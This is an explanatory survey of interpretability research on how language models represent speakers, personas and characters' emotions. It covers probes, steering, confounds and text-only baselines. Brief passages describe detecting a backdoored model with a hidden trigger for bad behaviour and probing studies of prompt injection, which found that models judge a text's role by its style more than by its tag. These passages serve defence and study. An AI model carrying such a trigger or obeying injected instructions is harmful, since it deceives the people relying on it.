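# Reading who is speaking from language model activations: studies of speaker and character representations

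## What it means to read a speaker from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can recover a good deal about the text from these numbers, including facts about the people talking in a dialogue. Researchers who study speaker representations try to find out which facts about speakers can be recovered, and whether the model uses them when it writes the next line.

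Suppose a short script opens with a note saying that Ruth has run the bicycle shop for thirty years and has little patience, while Colin started on Monday and apologises for everything. Ruth speaks first and tells him, "That wheel isn't true." Colin answers, "Sorry, I thought I had checked it." Each line follows the speaker's name and a colon. The note is the *character context*, the text that describes a character to the model before the character speaks. The name and colon are the *speaker cue*. In a chat system, the speaker cue is a role tag that marks a turn as the user's or the assistant's.

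### From a script to a vector

The model first cuts the script into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write each layer as an addition:

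h(after) = h(before) + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token position separately. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so each position has one running vector from the first layer to the last. This vector is called the *residual stream*, and most studies of speakers take their activations from it.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For position t, an attention head computes a weight A(t, t′) for each position t′ up to and including t. The weights sum to one. The head then adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

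update at t = Σ A(t, t′) · M h(t′)

Here M stands for matrices that belong to the head and stay the same for every text. At the bottom of the network, the word "checked" in Colin's line has the same vector as it has in any other text. One head may put most of its weight on the speaker cue and another on "Sorry", and after the additions the vector at "checked" contains something from both. Information can also travel in stages. For example, an early layer can add information from "apologises" in the opening note to the vector at the cue, and a later layer can add it from there to the vector at "checked". If Ruth had spoken the same words, their starting vectors would have been identical, so any difference higher up would have to come from the earlier text. Much of the experimental work on speakers relies on this.

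### What "who is speaking" can mean

The least information an activation could carry about the speaker is the turn's label, for example that the line follows the second name or that the turn belongs to the user. A label need not contain any information about the person. If the script labeled its speakers A and B, B would be Colin in this script and someone else in the next.

To recover Colin as a named individual, a method has to identify him in other scenes, and also when the cue reads "the apprentice". The model must also keep his attributes separate from Ruth's, which researchers call *binding*. Traits differ from individuals because characters can share them. Many fictional characters are apologetic, so a method that detects apologetic speech can be right about a new character, but no method can name that character correctly without further information.

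A chat model may produce Colin's apology because a system prompt told it "You are Colin", which makes Colin a *persona*, a character the model speaks as. If a user instead asked for a scene set in a bicycle shop, Colin is a character the model narrates. A chat model's default persona is the *Assistant*, which developers shape during post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a chat system. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around these distinctions, with 7,500 samples in which a small Gemma model answered as the Assistant, 30,000 in which it played one of four personas (including a janitor and a dog) and 5,000 in which it told a story.

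The line between persona and narrated character may be less firm than that design suggests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training and that post-training selects and refines one of them. In Anthropic's account, a user's request is one turn of a dialogue, and the model completes the other turn as an "Assistant" character would. If so, tools that work on a character like Colin have a fair chance of working on the Assistant. But Danilov and colleagues found that their personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and that their story characters lacked it, which is reason enough not to assume that the two kinds of speaker can be pooled in one dataset.

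### The tools

Suppose a researcher has stored the activations from one layer for a few hundred lines by Ruth and Colin. The most common tool is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression that the researcher fits to these vectors while the model itself stays frozen. For a choice between two speakers the probe is a logistic regression:

P(Colin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The fitting procedure finds the weights w and the offset b. If w·h + b comes to 2 for some line, the probe gives Colin a probability of 0.88. For a graded property, such as how apologetic a speaker is on a scale from one to seven, the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the w and b that minimise

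Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the stored lines, and y is the rating of each. The λ term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could fit almost any ratings. A probe that does well on new lines shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover the property. If the probe fails, the model may still hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

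A simpler tool needs no fitting. The *difference of means* subtracts one average from another:

v = mean(h for Colin's lines) − mean(h for Ruth's lines)

The product v·h then gives a score for any new line. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction of this kind for a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They used question-and-answer pairs that never mentioned the trigger, but the direction still separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one). They attributed this to the two groups lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The same could happen with Ruth and Colin, so a direction that separates them need not be where the model represents anything important about either.

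Both of these tools need labels. *Principal component analysis* does without, and looks for the unit vector u along which the activations vary most:

u = the unit vector that maximises Var(u·h)

Each further component does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. The largest variation may not be interesting; in a set of scripts, it might be the length of the line. But it can be. When Anthropic compared the activations of many personas, the leading component ran from roles such as evaluator and consultant to roles such as ghost and hermit in all three models they examined.

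*Sparse autoencoders* also work without labels, and find a far larger set of directions. They approximate each activation as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z says how much of each to use, by minimising

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z|

The second term pushes most entries of z to zero, so each activation uses only a few directions. Each direction with its coefficient is a *feature*, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts where it is active. One feature might track apologies, even if nobody had labeled apologies in the data. Among the method's problems, Barez and colleagues list features that duplicate each other and features that change with the random seed of the training run. They also report that ordinary probes detect a concept better than sparse autoencoders do when labels for it exist.

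*Steering* turns from reading to intervention. The researcher adds a direction v, from any of the tools above, to the activations while the model generates text:

h(steered) = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If Ruth begins to apologise when v is the "apologetic" direction, then v influences what the model writes. None of the other tools can show this causal effect, but the test is fairly coarse. Danilov and colleagues steered with strong coefficients so that a judge could see the effects, and Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector can disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

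### Decodable does not mean used

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies the main weakness of probes as the experiment's design, in which the researcher extracts the activations and fits a probe to them but doesn't test what the model does with them. It cites a test by Ravichander and others, who trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from these models. Similarly, an attention head may copy Colin's name into the activations at the word "checked" without any later layer using it.

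One remedy is to delete the information and watch the output. If w is the probe's direction, the deletion is

h(erased) = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting part of the activations makes Colin stop sounding like Colin, that part mattered. If nothing changes, the result shows very little, because the model may hold the same information along other directions or at other positions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its title that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Fitting a new probe after the deletion at least shows whether Colin is still readable from the activations.

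A probe's high accuracy does not measure how much of the activation a property accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied a model of recorded speech, where "speaker" means a human voice. Their probes identified the voice with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they note that these figures do not establish which matters more to the representation. To compare the two, they instead predicted activations from known properties and measured how much worse the prediction became when they left one property out.

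### Four confounds and their controls

A probe that tells Ruth's lines from Colin's 98% of the time may simply be detecting the speaker's name. The name appears just before the line, and attention can copy it to any later word in the script, so testing words further from the name does not rule this out. The control is to reassign names at random from script to script, or replace them with neutral labels, and see what the probe can still recover. In a related check on prompt wording, Danilov and colleagues changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as" and kept only the features that stayed active in at least 40% of samples under each version.

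A probe can pick up *topic* almost as easily. If Ruth talks about bicycle wheels and Colin about his bus home, a probe that detects bicycles will look like a probe that detects Ruth. The control is to keep the words fixed and change the speaker. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in ordinary text, does this for chat roles. It places the same web documents under tags such as system, user, assistant and tool, fits a probe on 630 documents and tests it on 70 others. Because every document appears under every role, the probe cannot use topic to identify the role.

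Whether *style* is a confound depends on the question. Apologising is both one of Colin's traits and a habit of wording, so detecting it may be enough for a study of traits. But if a program that only counts words does as well as the probe, the activations have added no information beyond the text. For this reason, *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes for harmful requests with a word-sequence classifier. One of its probes scored 99.6% on data like its training set but 29.5% on another benchmark, as one would expect if the probe had learned the phrasing of a dataset.

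The last of the four applies to *memorised works*. If *Hamlet* appeared many times in a model's training data, the model can attribute a famous line without any context, and changing the prince's name in the cue will not prevent this. Researchers avoid the problem by using scripts written for the experiment or texts published after developers collected the model's training data.

A probe can also score well by memorising words instead of using information already in the activations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels, which it could only do by memorising. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did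 almost equally well on the real task, but *selectivity*, the gap between a probe's real and random scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the one with a hidden layer.

For speakers, the natural control task gives each character one random label. A probe that learns that Ruth is a "1" and Colin a "0" is recognising individuals, and it could pass a test for patience in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) pairs this kind of control with another, in which the researchers shuffle the real labels within each group. Applied to a property that varies from line to line, such as whether Colin is lying, the shuffle keeps his overall rate of lying but breaks the link between the labels and particular lines. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on a random-label task dropped substantially when the underlying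 model was itself random, so a high control score partly reflects the activations. With characters, it may simply mean that the activations distinguish individuals well.

The other control is how the data is split into training and test sets. Shen and colleagues put recordings of every speaker in both sets, which works for telling known voices apart but would be a mistake when probing for a trait. If a probe for patience is trained on some of Ruth's lines and classifies the rest correctly, it may only be detecting Ruth. The test has to use *held-out characters*, who do not appear in the training data. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of characters than to the number of lines.

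### The context-to-speech map

A probe takes an activation and returns a label. The *context-to-speech map* takes an activation and returns another activation. Let c be a character's *context vector*, an activation or an average of activations from the character context; for Colin, it might be the average over the sentence about him in the opening note. Let s be his *speech vector*, the average over the tokens he speaks. The hypothesis is that

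s = Wc + b

up to some error, with one matrix W and one offset b for all characters. If activations have d entries, W is a d-by-d matrix. Equations of this shape have some precedent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted a matrix and an offset that turn a symbolic description of a simple sentence (who did what to whom) into a model's activation at the closing full stop, and accounted for over 60% of the variance in each of three large language models. Their input was a structure they had specified by hand, whereas c comes out of the model.

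The content of the hypothesis lies in the sharing of W and b, since a matrix of Colin's own could turn his context vector into any speech vector whatever. Writing the equation for both characters and subtracting removes the offset:

s(Colin) − s(Ruth) = W (c(Colin) − c(Ruth))

So the same W must map the difference between any two characters' contexts to the difference between their speech, even for characters who were not used to fit W.

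## How much the words alone reveal about the speaker

Both vectors in the context-to-speech map come from text, and a person or a fairly simple program could often name the speaker from the script alone. Researchers who study novels, films and chatbots were building such programs before probes of large language models became common, and a probe's score means little unless it is higher than the scores of these programs. Many of the programs are neural networks themselves, but "text-only" here means that they receive the text and nothing from inside the model under study.

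### Two lines from the bicycle shop

Suppose the speaker cues have dropped out of Ruth and Colin's script. One line reads "Sorry, that might have been me." Another reads "Yes, of course." For either line, the odds on the speaker are a product of two ratios:

P(Colin | line, context) / P(Ruth | line, context) = [P(line | Colin) / P(line | Ruth)] × [P(Colin | context) / P(Ruth | context)]

The first ratio on the right is the evidence from the words, and the second is the evidence from everything around them. The equation treats a speaker's choice of words as independent of the context, which is false of real conversation but harmless here. If the apology is 25 times as likely to come from Colin as from Ruth, his probability is 96% even without context. "Yes, of course." is about as likely from one as from the other, so the words barely change the odds. But if the previous line was "Ruth, could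 I borrow the truing stand?", the context might favour Ruth by 50 to 1, which would make her probability 98% from context alone.

Most lines fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a typical line of Colin's is 1.2 times as likely to come from him as from Ruth. One such line gives a 55% chance that he is the speaker. Twenty of them, if they are independent, give odds of 38 to 1. A character's voice can therefore be unmistakable over a whole chapter but almost useless for deciding who spoke one sentence.

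### Early vectors for characters

In the late 2010s, programs commonly represented a character by the word vector of the character's name, so every Danny in every film had the same vector. In *Representing Movie Characters in Dialogues*, Azab, Kojima and colleagues (2019) gave each character a separate vector and trained it on the words the character speaks and the people who speak just before and after. In one version, a network predicts each word of a turn from the vectors of the current, previous and next speakers.

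To test the vectors, Azab and colleagues had annotators watch 18 films and rate how closely each pair of characters was related, from 1 to 5. Similarity between the new vectors correlated with these ratings at 0.49, against about 0.20 for ordinary word vectors. However, a simple count of the turns two characters exchange, divided by how much they speak, reached 0.36 without a language model. Much of what the vectors encode may therefore be who talks to whom. The study did not test whether the vectors could identify the speaker of a line.

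Holgate and Erk (2021), in *“Politeness, you simpleton!” retorted [MASK]*, also studied which character a sentence mentions rather than who is speaking. They hid every mention of a character in 62 classic novels and gave each character a vector of 300 numbers, random at the start. A classifier had to decide whether a character's vector matched a hidden mention, as encoded by BERT, an earlier language model that uses the text on both sides of a word. The wrong candidates always came from the same novel, so the classifier could not succeed by telling one author from another.

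The classifier was right 74.4% of the time when the vectors kept updating after each answer, compared with 50% for guessing. When Holgate and Erk froze the vectors after the first third of each novel, accuracy dropped to 55.7% in the middle third and 57.2% in the last. They suggest that characters develop and their old vectors no longer fit them. But if characters developed steadily, accuracy should have been lower in the last third than in the middle, and it was slightly higher. It seems at least as likely that the updating vectors reflected information from recent pages, such as who was in the current scene.

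They then probed the vectors for gender and got 60.2%, which they considered favourable. But 1,533 of the 2,195 characters in that experiment were male, so always answering "male" would have scored about 70%. The classifier did better in a second test, where it correctly matched 61.6% of sentences about characters from the Wikipedia summaries of five novels, against a chance level near 50%. This is some evidence, though not much, that the vectors hold information about what the characters are like.

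### Distinct voices, anonymous sentences

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Encoders for this task learn to give similar vectors to texts by the same person and different vectors to texts by different people. In *Distinguishing Fictional Voices*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) tested such encoders on novels, treating each character as an author. They used the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, a set of 28 novels in which annotators have marked the speaker of every quotation.

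They pooled a character's quotations from one chapter, 21 on average, into a single vector. They compared it with a vector for each character in the rest of the book, then repeated the comparison with individual quotations in place of whole characters. The score is the AUROC from the previous section, here the chance, as a percentage, that the right candidate is more similar than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50.

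| Encoder | What its training emphasises | Against whole characters | Against single quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | style and topic together, from Reddit users | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| SBERT | the meaning of sentences | 67.3 | 55.1 |
| STEL | style, with topic held roughly constant | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| Emotion classifier | 28 emotions | 56.0 | 51.7 |

In the first column of scores, LUAR is well ahead, so most characters in these novels do have recognisable voices. In the second, every score is close to chance, and LUAR falls behind an encoder with no particular training in style. This is partly because, as with Colin's twenty lines, a single line gives much less evidence of the speaker than many lines together. LUAR's training may also contribute. Michel and colleagues point out that it learned to represent collections of texts, so it may handle a single sentence badly. STEL's poor result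 is also weak evidence about style in fiction, because STEL responds mostly to punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of contractions, which hardly vary between characters in a printed novel.

Scores on individual novels varied widely around these averages. LUAR's ranged from 68 to 91. A probe tested on only one book could therefore look excellent or mediocre because of the book rather than the language model.

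In a follow-up, *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) retrained this kind of encoder on English plays from the 15th to the 20th century. One version learned to separate characters within a scene, where topic is little help because everybody tends to discuss the same thing. Another learned to separate characters across a whole play. On the novels, with the query built only from quotations whose speaker the narrator names, the whole-play version raised the character score to 86.5, from 81.1 for the Reddit encoder. The best score on single quotations was only 58.9, from the scene version.

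### What the surrounding text adds

Quotation attribution is the task of naming the speaker of each quotation in a novel. Its difficulty depends heavily on how clearly the narrator identifies the speaker. One short exchange in *Pride and Prejudice* contains all three of the usual cases. An *explicit* quotation comes with a name ("said Mrs. Bennet"), and an *anaphoric* one comes with a pronoun or a common noun ("said he"). An *implicit* quotation comes with neither, as when Mr. Bennet answers "No, no. You forced me into visiting him last year" and the reader has to work out that he is replying to his wife.

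BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing novels, attributes quotations in an odd way. It replaces the quotation, and every other quotation nearby, with a placeholder. An encoder then processes what remains, which is mostly narration, and a small network φ scores each mention m of a character as the possible speaker of quotation q:

score(q, m) = φ(H(q), h(m))

Here h(q) is the encoder's vector at the placeholder and h(m) is its vector for the mention. The program chooses the mention with the highest score and looks up which character it refers to. The improved version that Michel and colleagues built for the follow-up used none of the words the characters say, and it correctly attributed 78.5% of the quotations in 22 novels and 66.4% of the implicit ones.

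They then added the voices:

score(q, m) = φ(H(q), h(m), v, u)

Here v is a voice vector for the candidate character, built from the character's explicit quotations, and u is a vector for the quotation itself. Accuracy rose to 80.2% overall and to 69.6% on implicit quotations, which are real but small gains. The choice of voice encoder made almost no difference. The whole-play encoder was clearly the best at telling characters apart, yet it gave 80.0%, while the Reddit encoder gave 80.1%, so better separation of voices did almost nothing to improve attribution.

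Context matters even more clearly in conversations between two people. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) worked with LIGHT, a collection of about 8,500 role-play dialogues set in a fantasy world. They had noticed that chatbots sometimes take on their partner's identity. In one exchange, a bot playing a kitchen helper tells a hunter that it is "just a poor hunter trying to make a living". Human evaluators found such mistakes in 6.45% of the bot's utterances and 35.1% of its conversations. The people who wrote the original dialogues made them in 1.34% of utterances.

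The researchers also trained separate classifiers to recognise the speaker of a line. From the line alone, a classifier picked the right one of 427 characters 10.4% of the time. With the four previous turns, it reached 87.3%. Most of that gain comes from the earlier turns narrowing the candidates to practically just the two people in the conversation. When the classifier only had to choose between those two, it scored 60.3% from the line alone, about ten points above chance, and 87.4% with the previous turns.

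Even those ten points may not come from style. For a line that begins "Hey there Mermaid!", the classifier gave the sea witch a 55% probability of being the speaker after two words and 99.8% after the third. When the researchers changed the name to "Sea Witch", the classifier immediately switched to the mermaid. People rarely address themselves by name, so a name inside the line can identify the speaker by elimination. Randomising the names in the speaker cues, which is the control for the name confound, does not remove this clue unless the researcher also changes the names that characters call each other.

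Shuster and colleagues also ran what would now count as an early probing experiment. They froze a chatbot and trained two extra layers on its internal representations to identify the speaker. Using the decoder, the half of the network that writes the reply, these layers picked the right one of 427 characters 39.3% of the time, and adding the encoder's representations raised this to 70.9%. The best classifier trained directly on the text reached 89.3%. Without that comparison, the probe's accuracy would have looked impressive, since it was well above chance. When the researchers trained the chatbot and the extra layers together, the decoder figure rose to 87.4%, but the chatbot became no better at staying in character. Evaluators found mistaken identity in 10.0% of its utterances, compared with 7.35% for the chatbot without this training.

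### Llama 3 and the memorised novel

A general language model that reads the chapter now does much better than all of these systems. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, a small model by present standards, long stretches of each novel with the quotations numbered and a list of the characters and their aliases. They asked it to name the speaker of each quotation in turn. Its accuracy on the 22 novels was 90.6%, compared with 78.5% for the improved BookNLP. Nearly all of the gain came from quotations without a name attached, where Llama scored 89.1% and BookNLP 68.9%. Llama was worse on explicit quotations, at 94.7% compared with 98.6%.

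Many of these novels are famous, and Llama may have seen them many times in training. Michel and colleagues checked for memorization in several ways. An existing test, name-cloze, hides a character's name in a short passage and asks the model to supply it. Llama scored only 4% on average and 0% on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 scores 42%. The researchers doubted that the test was sensitive enough for a model of this size, so they devised another. They gave Llama the title, the author and a passage with the speaker's name replaced by one that appears nowhere in the book. Llama could get the new name from the passage, so an answer with the original name would have to come from memory.

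Across the novels, attribution accuracy rose with the rate of answers from the passage (a rank correlation of 0.52) and had almost no relation to the rate of answers from memory (0.09). For explicit quotations alone, the correlation with answers from memory was 0.34 and statistically significant. To check whether Llama had memorised the annotations themselves, the study compared six novels whose annotations appeared after its training cutoff with six similar novels from the earlier release. It found no significant difference, although a comparison of six pairs could easily miss a modest one.

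The cleanest check used a novel published after the training cutoff, which they annotated by hand. Llama 3 8B attributed 97.9% of its quotations correctly, and the larger 70B version made three mistakes in 1,442. Memory cannot explain those scores. But BookNLP got 98.5% on the same book, far above its usual level, so the novel was easy, and the shows-no-memory result can't tell us how much memory contributed on harder ones. Even if Llama 3 8B relied little on memory, other models might rely on it more. GPT-4's score on *Dorian Gray* suggests that larger models remember much more, so a study that probes a large model on classic fiction would have to repeat the checks.

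### When the description is on the page

Chat personas usually begin with a summary of the character, unlike most novels. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, studied this case with film dialogues in which both speakers have a written biography. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues from the same collection and had it pick the target speaker's biography from three options. The two wrong biographies were the most similar to the correct one that the researchers could find. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

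On the original film dialogues, the judge was right 57.7% of the time from the target's lines alone. Adding the other person's lines raised accuracy only slightly, to 58.8%. Adding the other person's biography instead raised it to 80.5%, and adding both raised it to 82.0%. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that people adapt what they say to their listener, so their lines are easier to interpret when the listener is known. That may be right, but the judge could also be matching the biographies without paying much attention to the dialogue, since the biographies of two characters from one film may mention the same places, events or even each other. Running the test with the biographies and no dialogue would distinguish between these explanations.

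Human evaluators found the task very hard. On a mixture of film dialogues and dialogues written by a fine-tuned model, they scored 50.9% when they could see everything and 35.1%, about the level of guessing, when they could see only the target's lines.

When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B with the biographies and had it write the dialogue without fine-tuning, the judge identified the speaker from the target's lines alone 73.5% of the time, far more often than for real film dialogue. This seems to be because the model reused the biographies' wording. Rare words from the biographies appeared at a rate of 40.7% in these dialogues, compared with 5.2% after fine-tuning and 5.8% in the films. Of the results here, this one bears most directly on the context-to-speech map, because a speech vector taken from such a dialogue would resemble the context vector partly through shared vocabulary.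 A linear map could then predict one from the other even if the model did not represent the character at all.

### What a text-only baseline must contain

A language model computes its activations from the text and its trained weights, so no probe can recover more about a speaker than an ideal reader with the same text and background knowledge. When a probe beats a text-only program, it shows that the model has computed something the program could not, and that this information can be recovered with a linear readout. The result shows little if the program is weak.

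The program should get the same text as the model, up to the same point. The novel scores above are therefore not directly comparable, since BookNLP and Llama could both use a "said he" that came after the quotation, while in a model that processes text from left to right, the activations over the quotation contain nothing from later words. If the script prints "Colin:" before the line, the program may use it. It will then always identify the speaker correctly, and no probe can do better. An experiment with such cues has to test something they do not reveal, such as whether Colin is patient.

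Several baselines take so little effort to run that studies have little reason to omit them. One is the score for always giving the most common answer, which would have changed the interpretation of the gender probe's results. Word counts and a voice encoder should capture the style and topic of the lines. They should pool as many lines as the probe does, because an average over twenty lines is far easier to classify than a single line. A classifier trained on the preceding turns can use the order of speakers and the names they call each other. The strongest baseline will often be a language model that is given the text and asked directly about the speaker. It should be checked for memory of published works in the same way as the model under study.

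For the context-to-speech map, the baseline has to predict a vector instead of a label. A researcher can encode each character's description with a sentence encoder such as SBERT and fit a matrix from those vectors to the speech vectors, using the same training characters and the same penalty on large weights as for W. If this matrix does as well as W on held-out characters, the language model's context vectors add nothing to the prediction. The comparison should also include dialogues that reuse none of the rare words in the description, so that neither matrix can succeed through copied vocabulary.

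## Dialogue probes for whose turn it is

The speaker cue already shows whose turn it is, so researchers who study activations turn by turn are more interested in what else changes when the speaker changes. In a dialogue between Ruth and Colin, for example, they want to know whether the activations over Ruth's line contain information about Colin's mood, and whether the opening note's description of him is still present in the activations ten lines later.

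### The turn label by itself

In ordinary chat logs, users mostly ask questions and assistants mostly write long answers. A probe that learns from such logs to tell the two roles apart may only be detecting questions. One control, which came up earlier among the confounds, is to place the same document under every role tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, use this design to build what they call *role probes*. They took passages of web text that contained no instructions and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool output, the assistant's answer and the assistant's private reasoning. For each model they used 1,250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the role from the activation at a single token. The probe's output for the user role, for instance, is

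Userness(t) = P(user | h(t))

Each passage is the same under all five tags, so only the tag can make its activations differ. (If one tag is a token longer than another, the passage also starts one position later, and a probe could in principle use that.)

Researchers can apply the probe to other text, where the label and the style of the words may point to different roles. Ye and colleagues did this and found that models' internal assignment of roles followed style more than it followed the label.

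The same design would work for Ruth and Colin if every line appeared once after "Ruth:" and once after "Colin:". A probe could learn only the effect of the two names if the opening note were left out. With the note included, the two versions would also differ in any information about the characters that the model carries from the note to the line.

### Whose emotion, on whose turn

The most detailed study of speakers' turns, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), looked for directions that represent emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic chat model. The researchers use "emotion" to mean the concept of an emotion as it applies to someone in the text, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

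They began with stories that had one main character. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, telling it never to use the word. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards. To get each emotion's vector, they took the average for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed from the vectors the main directions of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

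A dialogue has two speakers, so a vector for anger could refer to either one. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write conversations of six to ten exchanges between a person and an AI, each with a randomly assigned emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. They then put the conversations into the standard chat format and sorted the activations by whose turn the tokens belonged to and whose emotion the researchers were trying to read.

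| | Tokens in the Human's turns | Tokens in the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **The Human's emotion** | present speaker | other speaker |
| **The Assistant's emotion** | other speaker | present speaker |

Each cell of this grid yields a vector for every emotion. To compare the cells, the study used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

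cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for the Human's emotion on the Human's turns closely matched those for the Assistant's emotion on the Assistant's turns. The two sets of vectors for the other speaker's emotion also closely matched each other, but the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. If the model had one direction for "the user is angry" and another for "the Assistant is angry", each character's vectors would instead have been similar no matter whose turn it was. If it only registered that somebody in the conversation was angry, all four sets of vectors would have been similar.

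For Ruth and Colin, this would mean that the activations over Ruth's line represent her anger along one direction and Colin's along another. When Colin answers, the two directions swap, so his anger lies along the one that previously represented hers.

A cosine near zero is not much evidence by itself. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so the cosine would also be near zero if the other-speaker vectors were noise. The close match between the two other-speaker cells is a good reason to think they were not. The study also computed how similar each emotion's vector was to every other emotion's, separately for each cell, and the 171-by-171 tables were much alike. Emotions with similar present-speaker vectors tend to have similar other-speaker vectors too.

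To check whether the pattern depended on the chat roles, the researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", first in plain transcripts and then in transcripts presented as a story told by the Assistant. Both versions gave vectors very similar to the originals. This fits the view in *The Persona Selection Model* that the Assistant is one of many characters the model can simulate. However, Sofroniew and colleagues say they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant.

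The present-speaker vectors also resembled the vectors from the stories but were not interchangeable with them. On short passages that imply an emotion without naming it, readings from one set accounted for about 66% of the variance in readings from the other, averaged over emotions. Agreement was much worse for "calm" and "loving".

The two kinds of vector may differ partly because they pick up differences in wording. In Ruth's lines, her own anger appears as "I've had enough", while Colin's appears, if at all, as "you seem upset". A project notice from December 2025, *Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models*, concerns the related question of whether models represent the distinction between "I" and "you" along a linear direction, but it gives no results.

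### What the other-speaker vectors do

Because the emotions were random, the other-speaker vector for anger is an average over turns in which the partner was angry and the speaker could feel anything. These turns might share a record of the partner's anger, or they might equally share the way people usually respond to an angry partner.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering. They prompted the model with "Hi, Claude." and added either a present-speaker or an other-speaker emotion vector while it wrote up to 50 tokens. The model wrote a plea for help with the present-speaker vector for fear and "You're safe" with the other-speaker vector for fear. The other-speaker vector for anger produced an apology for the inconvenience, and the one for nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." However, several of the twelve emotions gave no clear result. For example, with the other-speaker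 vector for surprise, the model wrote a welcome to a luxury car dealership.

The angles between the vectors suggest something similar. For six emotions with clear effects under steering, the researchers looked for the present-speaker vectors closest to each other-speaker vector. The closest to the partner's anger were "sorry" (0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332). The closest to the partner's nervousness were "impatient" and "grumpy", so the reactions are not always kind. Across all the emotions, the more agitated the partner's state was, the calmer the speaker's tended to be (a correlation of −0.47), but how pleasant the partner's emotion was had almost no relation to how pleasant the speaker's was.

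Only about 13% of the squared length of the other-speaker vector for anger lies along "sorry" (a cosine of 0.355), so the vector is not simply an apology. The overlap may also come partly from the way the dialogues were made. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair. If it was asked for a proud reply to an angry customer and made the speaker a little apologetic instead, the average would include some apology.

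The overlap makes a trait such as Colin's harder to measure. If Ruth is angry in most of the scenes a researcher collects, a probe for "apologetic" might respond to her anger in the activations over Colin's lines and still classify Colin correctly. To rule this out, the researcher would have to vary Ruth's mood independently of Colin's, as the emotion study did.

### When a person is mentioned again

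People also talk about others who are not taking a turn. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a statement then mentions both of them again. Such a text might read, "Ruth is furious but Colin is calm. She has gone to the bank, and he is minding the shop."

At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers onwards, as expected, since a word like "furious" is an unambiguous clue. The second mention of each person was more informative, because a word like "she" has no emotion of its own. In the early layers, the reading for Ruth's emotion at "she" would be low. In the later layers, the reading for the emotion of the person mentioned rose, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. In the example, the reading for "furious" would rise again at "she", and the reading for "calm" would rise again at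 "he".

To get this right, the model must have tracked which emotion belongs to whom, a case of binding. But the scenarios state the emotions outright, so attention may only have had to copy the right word from the previous sentence. The model could also match the two people by position if the second sentence mentions them in the same order as the first. The researchers did not intervene on the activation at "she" to see whether this changed what the model wrote next about Ruth.

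The result affects how a researcher should build a context vector. An average over the whole example would contain both "furious" and "calm" but would not show which one described Colin. An activation taken at "he" in a later layer should mostly contain Colin's emotion.

### The search for a lasting mood

The emotion vectors in Claude followed whichever emotion was relevant to the words at hand, rather than persisting as a person's mood usually does. If a character was still sad at lunch about bad news from that morning, the activations over a line about the menu might contain little sadness.

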